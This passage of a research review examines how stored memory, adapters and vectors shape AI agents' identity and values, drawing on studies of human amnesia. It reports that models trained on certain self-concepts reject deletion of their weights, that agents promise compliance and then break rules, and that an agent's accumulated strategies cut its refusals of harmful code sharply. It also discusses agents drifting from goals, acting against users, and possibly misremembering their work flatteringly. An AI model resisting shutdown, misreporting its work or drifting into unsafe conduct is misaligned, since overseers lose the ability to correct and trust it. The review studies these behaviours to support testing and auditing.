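| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.0% | 93.8% | −0.2 |

Only Gemma's improvement was statistically significant, and it moved Gemma from the least compliant of the three models to the most compliant. The shared text didn't make the models more alike, since the gap between the highest and lowest scores was 2.8 points without it and 3.3 with it.

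Replacing GLM with DeepSeek made no detectable difference to compliance. Kang and colleagues suggest that some pairs of models are compatible enough for external text to carry an agent's identity from one to the other. But the two models' compliance scores were within a point of each other without the text, so their weights explain the match equally well.

The experiment probably understates what a memory store can do. All three models complied more than 90% of the time anyway, which left little room for improvement, and the researchers wrote the three memories themselves instead of letting an agent accumulate them. They also removed the persona and the memories together, so we can't tell from the results which one helped Gemma.

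Asking the models about their values would not have revealed any of this. Before each problem, the researchers asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. Every model promised strong compliance in every run, even those where it later broke the rules.

The same kind of swap can measure competence. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had two small models, Qwen and Llama, write notes on 48 invented histories and then answer questions from each other's notes. Compared with reading its own notes, one model gained 9.9 points of accuracy and the other lost 13.3, probably because one of them wrote better notes. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed and Llama's kept 64.5%. When the models had to store facts in a fixed format, the swap made almost no difference. Similarly, Liu found that a new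 agent with the complete record did as well as the original. A successful transfer of this kind shows that the new model can find the facts, but the model could still use them for different ends.

### The same model with different notes

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) swapped memories between agents that all ran on one model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Fifty agents, each with its own persona and a memory it wrote itself, chatted on simulated social platforms for about 65 hours. In a separate run, the researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They saved copies of the agents at intervals and gave the copies personality tests with 105 measures.

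The researchers then combined one agent's persona with another's memory. Across 20 pairs of agents, an ordinary agent that kept its persona but received the authoritarian agent's memory moved an average of about 60% of the way towards the authoritarian agent's test profile. One that kept its memory but received the authoritarian persona moved almost as far on average. When the researchers restarted a simulated world with two agents' memories and conversations swapped, each agent behaved like the other from its next turn.

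The two shares add up to more than 100%, so persona and memory can't account for separate portions of the agent's character. The shares overlap because the authoritarian persona determined what went into the authoritarian memory.

This is a much larger effect than Kang and colleagues found. One store held three short memories, and the other held many hours of notes. Kang's memories also encouraged models to do what they already did most of the time, while the authoritarian memory pushed an agent away from its usual behaviour. However, all 20 pairs in Alisch's experiment shared the same extreme donor, and a milder one might have had less influence.

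Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied the opposite case, in which an agent kept the conversation but lost its persona. In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, began referring to Paul as somebody else. The software had supplied Paul's persona only on the first turn of a session. On later turns, the model still had the whole conversation but not the instruction to be Paul.

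Experiments reproduced the problem. With the persona present on every turn, none of 20 sessions failed. Without it, 37 of 40 did, after between one and 15 automated check-ins. Some of these agents returned to normal conversation when the user corrected them. The researcher then asked 18 of them, "who am I talking to right now?" Only one still answered as Paul, and most said they were Claude. All 17 agents in the comparison group, which had kept the persona, answered as Paul. (These counts use a scoring scheme that Fraile Navarro revised after the coders disagreed. The original scheme gave 0 of 18 and 15 of 17.)

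The record of having been Paul was therefore not enough to keep the agent speaking as Paul, though history did help for a while. After a conversation with a person in which the persona came up often, none of 20 agents lost the role on the next turn, even without the instruction. The weights are the most likely source of "I'm Claude", although the program running the agent still supplied its own basic system prompt, which may have contributed. A change of name also doesn't imply a change of values, and the experiment didn't test whether the agent's decisions changed too.

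In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether restoring an agent's original self-description also restores its behaviour. Tallam gave GPT-4.1-mini a cautious self-description, then replaced it with one that favoured quick, decisive answers. Under the second description, the agent stored memories of users who wanted speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the cautious description but left the memories in place. The agent's decisiveness score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 with the new description and memories, and 5.4 after the restoration, so 68% of the increase remained.

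Tallam treats the remainder as drift that the restoration failed to undo. A more innocent explanation is that users had asked for quick answers and the agent remembered. No comparison agent met the same users under the cautious description, so the experiment can't show that the temporary description had a lasting effect. It does show that adding memories moved the score from 2.0 to 5.4 while the weights and self-description stayed the same. The test was small, with only five tasks, and another model was the judge.

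### People who lost their memories

Amnesia is the nearest human equivalent of emptying an agent's memory store. *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient* (Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom, 1996) describes a student, W.J., who hit her head and temporarily lost her memories of roughly the previous six months, including her first term at university. During the amnesia, she rated how well various traits described her at university. She rated them again three weeks later, when her memories had returned, and the two sets of ratings agreed.

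Rathbone and colleagues (2009) object that W.J. may have relied on memories from before the lost period. That's possible, but *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* (Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues, 2016) reports that her description of herself at university only weakly matched her description of herself at high school. If she had simply described her earlier self, the match should have been closer.

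K.C., whom the psychologist Endel Tulving described in 1993, is a stronger case. A motorcycle accident in 1981 left him unable to recall any event from his life and changed his personality. *Memory as Social Glue* reports that he had been extroverted and thrill-seeking and became reserved and tranquil. More than ten years later, his ratings of his own traits agreed with his mother's ratings of him as he was then, not as he had been before the accident. He had somehow learned what his new personality was like, although he couldn't recall anything he had done since it changed.

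Tulving's explanation was that K.C. had updated his general knowledge about himself, much as people know facts without remembering when they learned them. Juskenaite and colleagues suggest that such patients may instead imagine a situation, notice how they feel inclined to act, and infer the trait from that. An agent with an empty store could do something similar, since its weights will produce an answer to "what would you do if a manager asked you to skip this check?" The promises in Kang's experiment show why that answer is unreliable.

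Some amnesic patients describe themselves inaccurately. *Who Are You?* followed seven patients whose self-ratings stayed stable for a year but differed from their caregivers' ratings. Juskenaite and colleagues discuss K.R., a patient with Alzheimer's disease who described the personality she had before her illness. An agent's file describing itself could go out of date in the same way.

Amnesia affects values differently from emptying an agent's store. Years of experience had shaped the brain that produced W.J.'s habits before she hit her head, and losing her memory of those experiences didn't undo the habits. An agent whose store is emptied loses everything it has picked up since it started work and returns to the dispositions that training and its instructions gave it.

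Other people seem to care more about such dispositions than about memories. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) asked relatives of patients with one of three degenerative diseases how far the patient still seemed to be the same person (248 relatives, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory*). Moral change had the largest effect on their answers, and amnesia had no measurable effect. Frontotemporal dementia, which can make people dishonest or less empathetic, disrupted perceived identity the most. Later researchers caution in *The moral self and moral duties* that such answers partly reflect how similar a person seems to their former self, rather than whether they are still the same person.

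*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) instead places an agent's continuity in its stored identity, memory and code, and treats the model as a replaceable part. This is a sensible way to decide which program should finish an interrupted task, but it doesn't establish that the agent will behave as before, which the paper treats as a separate question. If users judge agents as these relatives judged patients, an agent that remembers every conversation but has become dishonest will not seem like the same agent.

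### A self that edits its past

In people, the self also influences memory. Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms for this, and an agent wouldn't need the same things for all of them.

Martin Conway and Christopher Pleydell-Pearce argued in 2000 that a "working self", a hierarchy of currently active goals, controls what a person stores and recalls. Somebody training for a marathon will remember past runs more easily than past dinners. An agent has a simple version of this, because a model writes and searches its notes for a particular task. But the task usually ends with the session, while a person's goals last for years and compete with one another. The part of an agent's instructions that specifies what to save is the closest thing it has to a lasting working self.

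Dan McAdams's theory of narrative identity holds that people make sense of their lives by building a continuing story of who they are and how they became that person. Language models write such stories very well, and a memory store can keep one between sessions. It is harder to say whether there is a continuous self behind the story, and what a model treats as itself depends at least partly on training. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models to identify with different things, then proposed changes to the models. Those trained to identify with their weights together with their tools, access and memory rejected the deletion of their weights in 19% to 70% of responses. For four of the five base models tested, these versions rejected it less often than versions trained to identify with their weights alone.

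Michael Ross proposed in 1989 that people, who often can't recall what they used to think, start from what they think now and adjust it using a theory about how much people change. If they believe attitudes are stable, they recall their old opinion as closer to their present one than it was, and if they believe a course improved their skills, they recall their earlier skills as worse than they were. This mechanism requires neither a lasting self nor a motive, so an agent could easily make the same kind of error. When a model merges a history that has gaps with a recent note that says "does not fly", it may conclude that the user never flew.

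Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, looked for a bias that does depend on a motive. In five experiments, 3,190 people each decided five times how to divide money with a stranger. Later they had to recall the average amount they had given, and they earned more for accuracy. In four of the experiments, they had also said what they considered fair.

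People who gave less than their own standard tended to remember giving more than they had (*d* = 0.54, 0.30 and 0.40 in three experiments). People who met their standard showed no such bias. But in the third experiment, 79 of the 143 people who fell short made no error.

The researchers separated motive from inference by looking at people who gave more than they thought was fair. If people who have forgotten what they gave simply guess something close to what they think is fair, this group should remember giving less than they actually had. They didn't, and people's errors moved towards the amount they thought was fair only when that made them look better.

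Another experiment forced people to make choices that earlier participants had made freely, to remove their responsibility for those choices. Those whose forced choices fell below their own standard still showed some bias (*d* = 0.28). The bias appeared in the 79 who felt responsible anyway (*d* = 0.50) but not in the 138 who felt no responsibility (*d* = 0.05). This fits a motive to protect one's self-image, but feeling responsible was not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

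There is little reason to assume that a language model needs to protect its self-image, but training might still produce something similar, for example if people reward it for reports that make its work sound successful. Carlson's design could test this on agents. Researchers would have an agent state a standard and let the agent fall short of it on some tasks and exceed it on others. They would then delete the logs and check the agent's notes. If the notes erred towards the standard in both cases, that would suggest the model fills gaps with what it expects. Errors only in the flattering direction would suggest something closer to a motive.

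### What accumulated experience does to conduct

Stored experience can change what an agent does even without a motive. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of software problems and write down strategies that had helped. They then asked it for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context.

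| Coding agent | Refused harmful requests | Produced working harmful code |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| With its own strategies | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| With its strategies and a warning | 66.9% | 13.1% |

Warning the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision restored only a little over a quarter of the lost refusals. The weights were the same in every row, so the store caused the change, and removing the store would reverse it. The comparison doesn't show which part of the strategies was responsible, since any long block of coding advice might have made the model treat a harmful request as one more programming task.

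Shao and colleagues also gave seven models short histories of past customer interactions and the ratings each had received. In one, a service agent had received high ratings after giving refunds. The models then handled a new case in sales, service, medicine or finance. On average, they acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases, and in none when they had no memory. The researchers wrote the 40 cases to elicit this behavior, so the figure doesn't measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

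A longer simulation suggests how such a habit can start. A customer-service agent behaved safely for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, its rate of unsafe answers had jumped. This was a single run, but occasional checks can easily miss such a sudden change.

Sometimes an agent applies a genuine stored preference in the wrong place. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested eight models on 105 professional scenarios with memories of user traits, such as impatience or care with money, that had no bearing on the task. The models chose worse settings for their tools at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 when the memories were neutral. For example, a note about bargain hunting might lead an agent to pick a backup plan too cheap for a hospital.

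Other research studies goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from the goal in its instructions. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found some drift in every agent it tested, and attributed it partly to agents becoming more likely to continue patterns as the context gets longer. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the work with newer models. The agents managed a simulated stock portfolio with instructions to maximize profit, while messages urged them to put the environment first. Apart from the old GPT-4o-mini, the models showed practically no drift over 30 steps.

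The researchers then let the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. This works as a swap test because a model with the same weights and instructions receives a different history. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally kept drifting. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 returned to the goal, but in a longer test with a planned change of goals, only GPT-5.1 did so consistently. All these models date from 2025. The histories were in the context of a running session rather than a memory store, but an agent that loads an old log at the start of a session is in much the same position.

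### Getting worse at a task, or wanting something else

Some of these agents may have kept their goals but become worse at pursuing them. Lam and colleagues distinguish the gradual distortion of facts from the strengthening of poor working methods, and neither requires the agent's goal to change. In Menon's longer test, many models recognized the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the shares they already held, although their instructions told them to use the whole budget. Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift, but a model that invests all its new money correctly doesn't seem to have adopted a different goal. In the simpler takeover test, GPT-5-mini struggled to follow the goal fully under a vaguer prompt but followed it consistently once the prompt said that the budget included shares it already held, so a misunderstanding of the task explains its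 earlier behaviour better than a new value does.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, studied only competence, measured by how often agents succeeded at fixed tasks such as finding and moving objects in a simulated home. In seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, agents that could retrieve both raw records and stored lessons did worse than agents with raw records only. With Llama-4-Scout on the household tasks, adding stored lessons lowered the success rate from 41.6% to 33.3%. An agent that wrote advice for the task at hand and then discarded it reached 54.7%.

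The paper proposes that a bad rule leads to bad actions, the log records those actions, and the model later derives the same rule from the log. Deleting the rule therefore may not get rid of it permanently. The researchers found associations between old and new rules that fit this account but don't prove it.

The same loop could preserve a value. Suppose an operator deletes the line "refund anyone who complains". The log still contains refunds followed by high ratings, and the next rewrite may well recover the rule from them.

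The distinction between lost competence and changed values matters because different tests detect them. Success rates reveal lost competence, but an agent whose values have changed may still succeed at everything it attempts. To detect changed values, a tester needs cases where two goals require different actions, such as when a refund would please a customer but violate company policy. Even then, an agent might grant the refund because it misread the policy. If it still grants the refund after someone explains the policy and it restates the policy correctly, a change in values is a more likely explanation than a misreading.

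### Memory as an anchor or as a way in

The best argument that memory can anchor values is that text can state a commitment explicitly and keep it in the model's context. Gemma followed the rule more often when it had a persona and memories of resisting pressure, and the improvement was largest, at 10 points, when somebody argued that the rule didn't apply. A persona can also be restored more easily than a person's principles. In all ten sessions where Fraile Navarro restored Paul's persona at the critical moment, Paul came back.

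A model's history can keep it pursuing a goal that the operator has withdrawn, so this persistence is useful only when the goal is the right one. In another of Menon's tests, a model first pursued profit, and then its system prompt changed to favour low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Messages in the simulation also urged them to do so, so the history wasn't the only influence.

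The best argument that values can change through memory is in Seth Herd's 2025 post, *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*. Herd worries that an agent that learns from its work may become one that nobody has tested. Shao's coding agent fits this worry closely because it wrote its strategies while doing legitimate work, and nobody attacked it or gave it harmful lessons.

Most of the evidence that stored text keeps an agent's values stable comes from text that people wrote and the agent couldn't edit, whereas much of the evidence that it changes them comes from text that agents accumulated. This suggests keeping commitments in a frozen store or the system prompt, apart from the notes an agent writes for itself. Separation won't be enough on its own, though, because the personas in Alisch's experiment were fixed and borrowed memories still moved agents more than halfway towards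 somebody else's profile.

Developers therefore need to test the agent with the memory it has built up, and repeat the test as the memory grows. If they had tested Shao's coding agent only with an empty store, they would have seen a refusal rate of 99.4% and missed the 45-point drop after it accumulated memory.

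## Memory kept in weights or vectors instead of text

Emptying the memory store of Shao's coding agent would have restored its refusals, because its weights never changed. This would not work if the developer had also trained the weights on the agent's sessions. An agent can keep memories in its weights or in vectors, which are lists of numbers that a model processes directly. These memories are more like the overlapping traces in a brain than entries in a notebook, so more of the findings about human memory may apply to them.

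Most agents in use today don't store what they learn in weights or vectors, though there may be exceptions. *Route to Remember* (Fang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the memory of production agents as almost exclusively text, and *RPMem* (2026) also calls external text the dominant approach. A company can retrain one shared model on feedback from all its users, but this changes the weights without giving any single agent a memory of its own. The systems that keep an agent's experience in weights or vectors are mostly research prototypes, tested on fairly small models.

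### Training an agent on its own sessions

Retraining a whole model for each user would be expensive, so many of these systems train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leave the original weights alone. The most common kind, called LoRA, turns a table of weights *W* into

$$W' = W + BA$$

where *B* and *A* are narrow tables with far fewer numbers than *W*. A developer can remove the adapter again, or keep a different one for each user.

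Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory*, train the adapter while the agent is working, an approach called test-time training. When a session fills the context, the agent writes questions and answers about what has happened. A short training run fits the adapter to these answers, and the system then clears the context and carries no text forward. In Du's equations the weights θ had no time index, but here part of them changes:

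$$\Delta_{t+1}=\mathcal{T}(\Delta_t, D_t),\qquad a_{t+1}\sim \pi_{\theta_0+\Delta_{t+1}}$$

θ₀ is the original model, Δ is the adapter, *D* is the set of questions and answers, and 𝒯 is the training run. For the remark about flying, the agent might write "Does the user fly in winter?" with the answer "Not if there is another way." If it writes only "No", the adapter learns the same error that rewriting put into the file. A developer can save and read the questions and answers, but can't read what the adapter learned from them.

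Fang and colleagues found that the training method matters a lot. From notes on each session, they have the model write three kinds of example: rephrased questions about a fact, false statements to correct, and questions about things the user never mentioned, which the model should decline to answer. The model with the adapter then answers questions without notes, while the original model, with recent notes in its context, scores every word of the answer. Training brings the two models' word probabilities closer together.

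They tested this on 1,438 questions about eight users, asking each question right after the session that made it answerable. The adapter answered 59.9% correctly, compared with 47.8% for a system that retrieved notes as text and 51.9% for one with the extracted notes in its context. An adapter trained on the same examples in the ordinary way scored 36.9%. The advantage over text shrank from 9.4 points for a model with 4 billion weights to 1.2 points for one with 27 billion.

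The adapter also forgot faster. When the researchers repeated the questions 80 sessions later, its score had fallen to 32.4%, while text retrieval still scored 40.1%. But it kept declining to answer questions about things the user had never mentioned, doing so 81.7% of the time at first and 88.1% after 100 sessions. The agent kept this habit even as it lost facts, a little like the amnesic patients whose dispositions outlasted their memories.

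In one version, the previous session's trained model scored the answers instead of the original model. Errors built up from session to session, and the score collapsed in later sessions. Going back to the original model and the notes raised the score by about 14 points. Writing each summary from the last one causes the same problem, and the remedy is much the same.

### Why new learning damages old

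The theory of fast and slow memory systems, mentioned earlier as a reason to keep raw episodes, is also the usual explanation for this kind of forgetting. James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed it in 1995 as complementary learning systems theory. As Suri and Manocha (2026) summarize it in *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs*, the brain needs both systems because the fast one, in the hippocampus, doesn't integrate episodes, and the slow one, in the neocortex, loses detail. In the theory, the neocortex learns slowly while the hippocampus replays new episodes among older material, because learning each new episode at full speed would damage whatever else the same neocortical connections store.

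The toy network that stored the trips to Oslo and Bergen shows where the damage comes from. A standard way to teach it a new answer *v* for a cue *k* is to change its weights by

$$\Delta W=\eta\,(v-Wk)\,k^{\top}$$

where η is the learning rate and *v* − *Wk* is the current error. What the network returns for another cue *k*′ then changes by

$$\Delta W k'=\eta\,(k\cdot k')\,(v-Wk)$$

The damage grows with the learning rate and with the overlap between the cues. If the overlap is 0.4 and η is 1, one step corrects the Oslo memory completely and shifts the Bergen memory by 0.4 times the correction. A lower learning rate only delays the damage, because many small steps on Oslo alone eventually shift Bergen just as far. The network also has to be trained on Bergen. If training alternates between the two with η still at 1, each full round leaves only 16% of the remaining error. This is possible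 only if the correct Bergen memory has been kept somewhere. In the theory, the hippocampus keeps it, and in an agent a raw record could.

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) did roughly what the theory warns against. They trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, without repeating old material. Its score on other general-knowledge questions, based on how well its answers overlapped with the correct ones, fell by 89% when training could change every weight and by 71% with a LoRA adapter.

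Their own method, which reduces the overlap, caused a drop of only 11%. It replaces one layer of the model with a table of a million slots, and the model reads only a few of these for each word. Some slots serve general purposes such as grammar, so each update trains only the 500 slots that the model reads much more for the new fact than for ordinary text. Training every slot that the model read for the fact still caused severe forgetting.

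Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, added such tables to a smaller existing model and trained it on medical exam questions:

| Training method | Gain on medical questions, in points | Loss on general knowledge, in points |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 5.4 | 9.3 |
| LoRA adapter | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| Selected slots only | 2.5 | 0.4 |

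The selective method forgot very little here, but it also learned about half as much. Lin and colleagues had found no such drop in learning, so it may depend on the model or the task.

Forgetting may also be avoidable without special layers. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model with enough capacity forgets much less if it generates its own practice material and mixes it with the new data. Most of these experiments used tiny models of up to 46 million weights. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) also finds that self-generated practice reduces forgetting. By contrast, the model in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) wrote its own training data but had no protection against forgetting, and its performance on earlier tasks gradually declined as updates accumulated.

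Fang and colleagues retrained their adapter on its stored old answers. This improved its recall of older facts, but it did much worse on facts that had changed, because the retraining reinforced the outdated values.

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that copies the brain more closely. The model periodically moves what it has learned from fast-changing weights into newly activated, slower-changing ones, so that new knowledge doesn't overwrite old. It then trains on material it generates itself, which the paper calls dreaming. Anthropic uses the same word for rewriting text files, but here dreaming changes the model's weights.

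### Memories that only a model can read

Many text stores use vectors to choose which notes to retrieve. An auditor can still read every note, but can't tell from the vectors why the search returned "likes trains" instead of "does not fly". If a developer replaces the program that computes the vectors, the agent may retrieve different notes even though their text hasn't changed.

In other designs, the recalled memory is itself a set of vectors. *MemGen* (Zhang, Fu and Yan, 2025) adds two adapters to a model whose own weights stay fixed. As the model works, one adapter determines when a memory would help. The other, called the weaver, generates a few vectors suited to the current situation and inserts them into the model's processing. The lasting memory is in the weaver's weights, and the weaver uses it to construct new vectors each time. This is closer to human recall than reading a text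 file is.

When the researchers converted the vectors into words, they got gibberish with some odd patterns, such as strings ending in "_pick". They then removed groups of similar vectors and counted the agent's mistakes. Removing one group led to more planning failures, and removing another led to more errors in using tools and formatting answers. They conclude that the system has developed a human-like hierarchy of planning, procedural and working memory. That seems too strong, since they named the groups after the failures that increased, and some groups affected several kinds of failure. But the experiment does show that a developer can test what an unreadable memory does by removing parts of it.

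Some memories stored as vectors can be turned back into readable text. *NextMem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains one adapter to compress a passage into 15 vectors and another to recover the text from them. On five datasets, the recovered text matched the original with scores of 0.86 to 0.98, where 1 means the same words. Even 0.98 may not be enough for an audit, because a long passage could score that high and still be missing a phrase such as "if there is another way". Without the original, the auditor wouldn't know the phrase was missing.

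The recovered text can also be a poor guide to what the model gets from the vectors. On one set of questions, the model answered 94% correctly from the original text, 81% from the recovered text, and 52% from the vectors directly.

### Combining text and weights

Suri and Manocha built a system modelled on the two stores in the theory. A trained network reads the model's internal activity during each session and produces an adapter in a single pass, without training on the user's conversations. The adapter stays the same size however many sessions there are. The system also keeps the original conversations as text and searches them with vectors.

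The search missed the relevant passage for 36% of questions on one benchmark, and the adapter raised scores on those questions by 12 to 15 points. When the researchers supplied the right passage, the adapter still added about 5 points for two of the three models and nothing for the third. They take this as evidence that the weights hold information the text doesn't supply. But some of the gain may come from the adapter making the model better at answering this kind of question for any user. Their comparison with an untrained, random adapter can't rule this out, but a comparison with an adapter built from someone else's conversations could.

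The adapter is a poor memory by itself. Without the text, it answered only 22% to 24% of questions correctly, compared with 48% to 55% for the full system.

Fang and colleagues check the adapter's answers against the stored notes. If the notes don't support an answer, the original model writes a new one from them. This raised the overall score from 59.9% to 66.1%, mostly by improving results on questions that the agent should decline. It correctly declined 99.4% of these, up from 81.7%. There is no way to look up whether an adapter holds a fact, whereas a search of the notes can return nothing relevant. Fang's adapter sometimes invented a salary or a body weight that the user had never given. However, the check made the agent less accurate at correcting false statements about the user (66.1%, down from 76.0%).

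The designs keep different parts of what makes a text store unlike human memory:

| Design | Can people read it? | Can a developer save and restore versions? | Is it separate from the weights? | Can a developer freeze and audit it? | Does the model write its own summaries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes searched by vectors | Yes, but not the reasons for selecting a note | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it writes the notes |
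| Adapter trained on the agent's own questions and answers (Ren and colleagues) | No | Yes | No, but it can be removed | Freeze yes, audit only by testing | Yes, as training examples |
| Memory slots inside the model (Lin and colleagues) | No | Yes | No | Freeze yes, audit only by testing | Only if it writes the training data |
| Vectors composed at recall (MemGen) | No | Yes | No, the weaver's weights hold it | Freeze yes, audit only by testing | It composes vectors, not sentences |
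| Vectors that turn back into text (NextMem) | Nearly | Yes | Yes | Yes, as far as the recovered text is accurate | No, it tries to keep everything |
| Conversations plus an adapter (Suri and Manocha) | Only the conversations | Yes | Only the conversations | Freeze both, read only the conversations | No |

Comparing two saved versions of a text file shows which sentence changed. Saved weights can be restored, but they can't be read this way. Suri and Manocha's adapters contain between 2.4 and 4.7 million numbers and take up about 7 MB, so a developer can easily keep one for every day and restore any of them exactly. But comparing Monday's adapter with Tuesday's gives a long list of changed numbers and no statement about flying. Restoring Monday's adapter also removes everything the agent learned on Tuesday, while in a text store the developer can delete just the false line.

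### A frozen file and a changing agent

Suppose the travel agent's file is read-only and contains the line "User would rather not fly in winter if there is another way." Every night, the developer trains an adapter on the agent's past sessions, many of which ended with a train booking and a satisfied user. After six months, the agent no longer offers flights, even when the train takes nine hours.

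An auditor who checks the file will find the right sentence, an unchanged hash and no edits in the version history. These findings are accurate, but they don't explain why the agent stopped offering flights. The training may have given the agent a general habit of booking trains or changed how it interprets "another way".

The swap test can separate these explanations if the developer has kept the original weights. Let *b(W, M)* be the chance that the agent offers a flight, with *W*₀ the original weights, *W*ₜ the trained ones and *M* the frozen file. As before, *E* is the difference that the file makes to a given model. Then

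$$b(W_t,M)-b(W_0,M)=\underbrace{b(W_t,\varnothing)-b(W_0,\varnothing)}_{\text{habit without the file}}+\underbrace{E_{W_t}-E_{W_0}}_{\text{changed use of the file}}$$

Suppose the original model offers a flight 90% of the time without the file and 60% with it, while the trained model offers one 70% of the time without the file and 10% with it. With the file, training lowers the rate by 50 points. A new habit accounts for 20 of those points, because the rate falls by that much even without the file. The other 30 come from the agent giving the same sentence in the file more weight.

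The auditor would also miss facts that the agent has learned but never written down. If the user mentioned an illness in one session, training may have stored that fact in the adapter. Searching the file wouldn't find it, and deleting the file wouldn't remove it.

Losses are just as hard to see. In one of Fang's experiments, the share of questions about things the user had never mentioned that the model handled correctly fell from 88% to 1% when the researchers left out the examples that taught it to decline them. Someone reading only the notes about the user could not have noticed this, because the change was in the training examples. Training on narrow material might similarly weaken a safety rule that the model learned before release, although Lin and Gupta tested knowledge, not rules.

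Freezing the text still has some value because the developer can compare the agent's answers with it, as in Fang's check. This comparison works for facts in the file, but not for habits the file doesn't describe. An auditor of such an agent would need the saved adapters, training examples and session logs, and test cases to run after every update, though these tests will only find changes that somebody thought to look for.

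### Which human findings apply now

Interference is the clearest case. When training changes a model's weights, new material damages old knowledge, as typically happens in people. When models read a list of updates instead, the old entries interfered with the new ones. But people don't lose most of their general knowledge by learning 1,000 trivia facts, as a model can when its weights are changed.

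Findings about how people lose track of a memory's source should also apply more to memory kept in weights than to text. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists precise source tracking as an advantage of external stores. An adapter that has learned "the user lives in Seattle" has no field for who said so. A developer could train it to name its sources, but it would be recalling them and could get them wrong, as people do.

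An agent with memory in its weights also has something to compare a note with. If somebody changes the file to "loves flying in winter", the adapter may still make the old answer more likely, so the agent could notice a mismatch, much as Risko's students could. But if the developer trains the adapter on sessions that used the false note, deleting the note no longer removes the false belief.

Reconsolidation still doesn't apply, because answering a question doesn't change a model's weights. They change only if the system later trains on that answer, and then a mistake in it can become part of the memory. This resembles the re-encoding that Rugg and Renoult describe, but a developer can prevent it by leaving the agent's own answers out of the training data.

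Time alone doesn't weaken an adapter either. Fang's adapter forgot because training continued for another 80 sessions, and a copy saved before those sessions would still answer as it did then. A developer can ask the January and December adapters the same question about flying as often as necessary without changing either, while the friend can only say what she remembers now.
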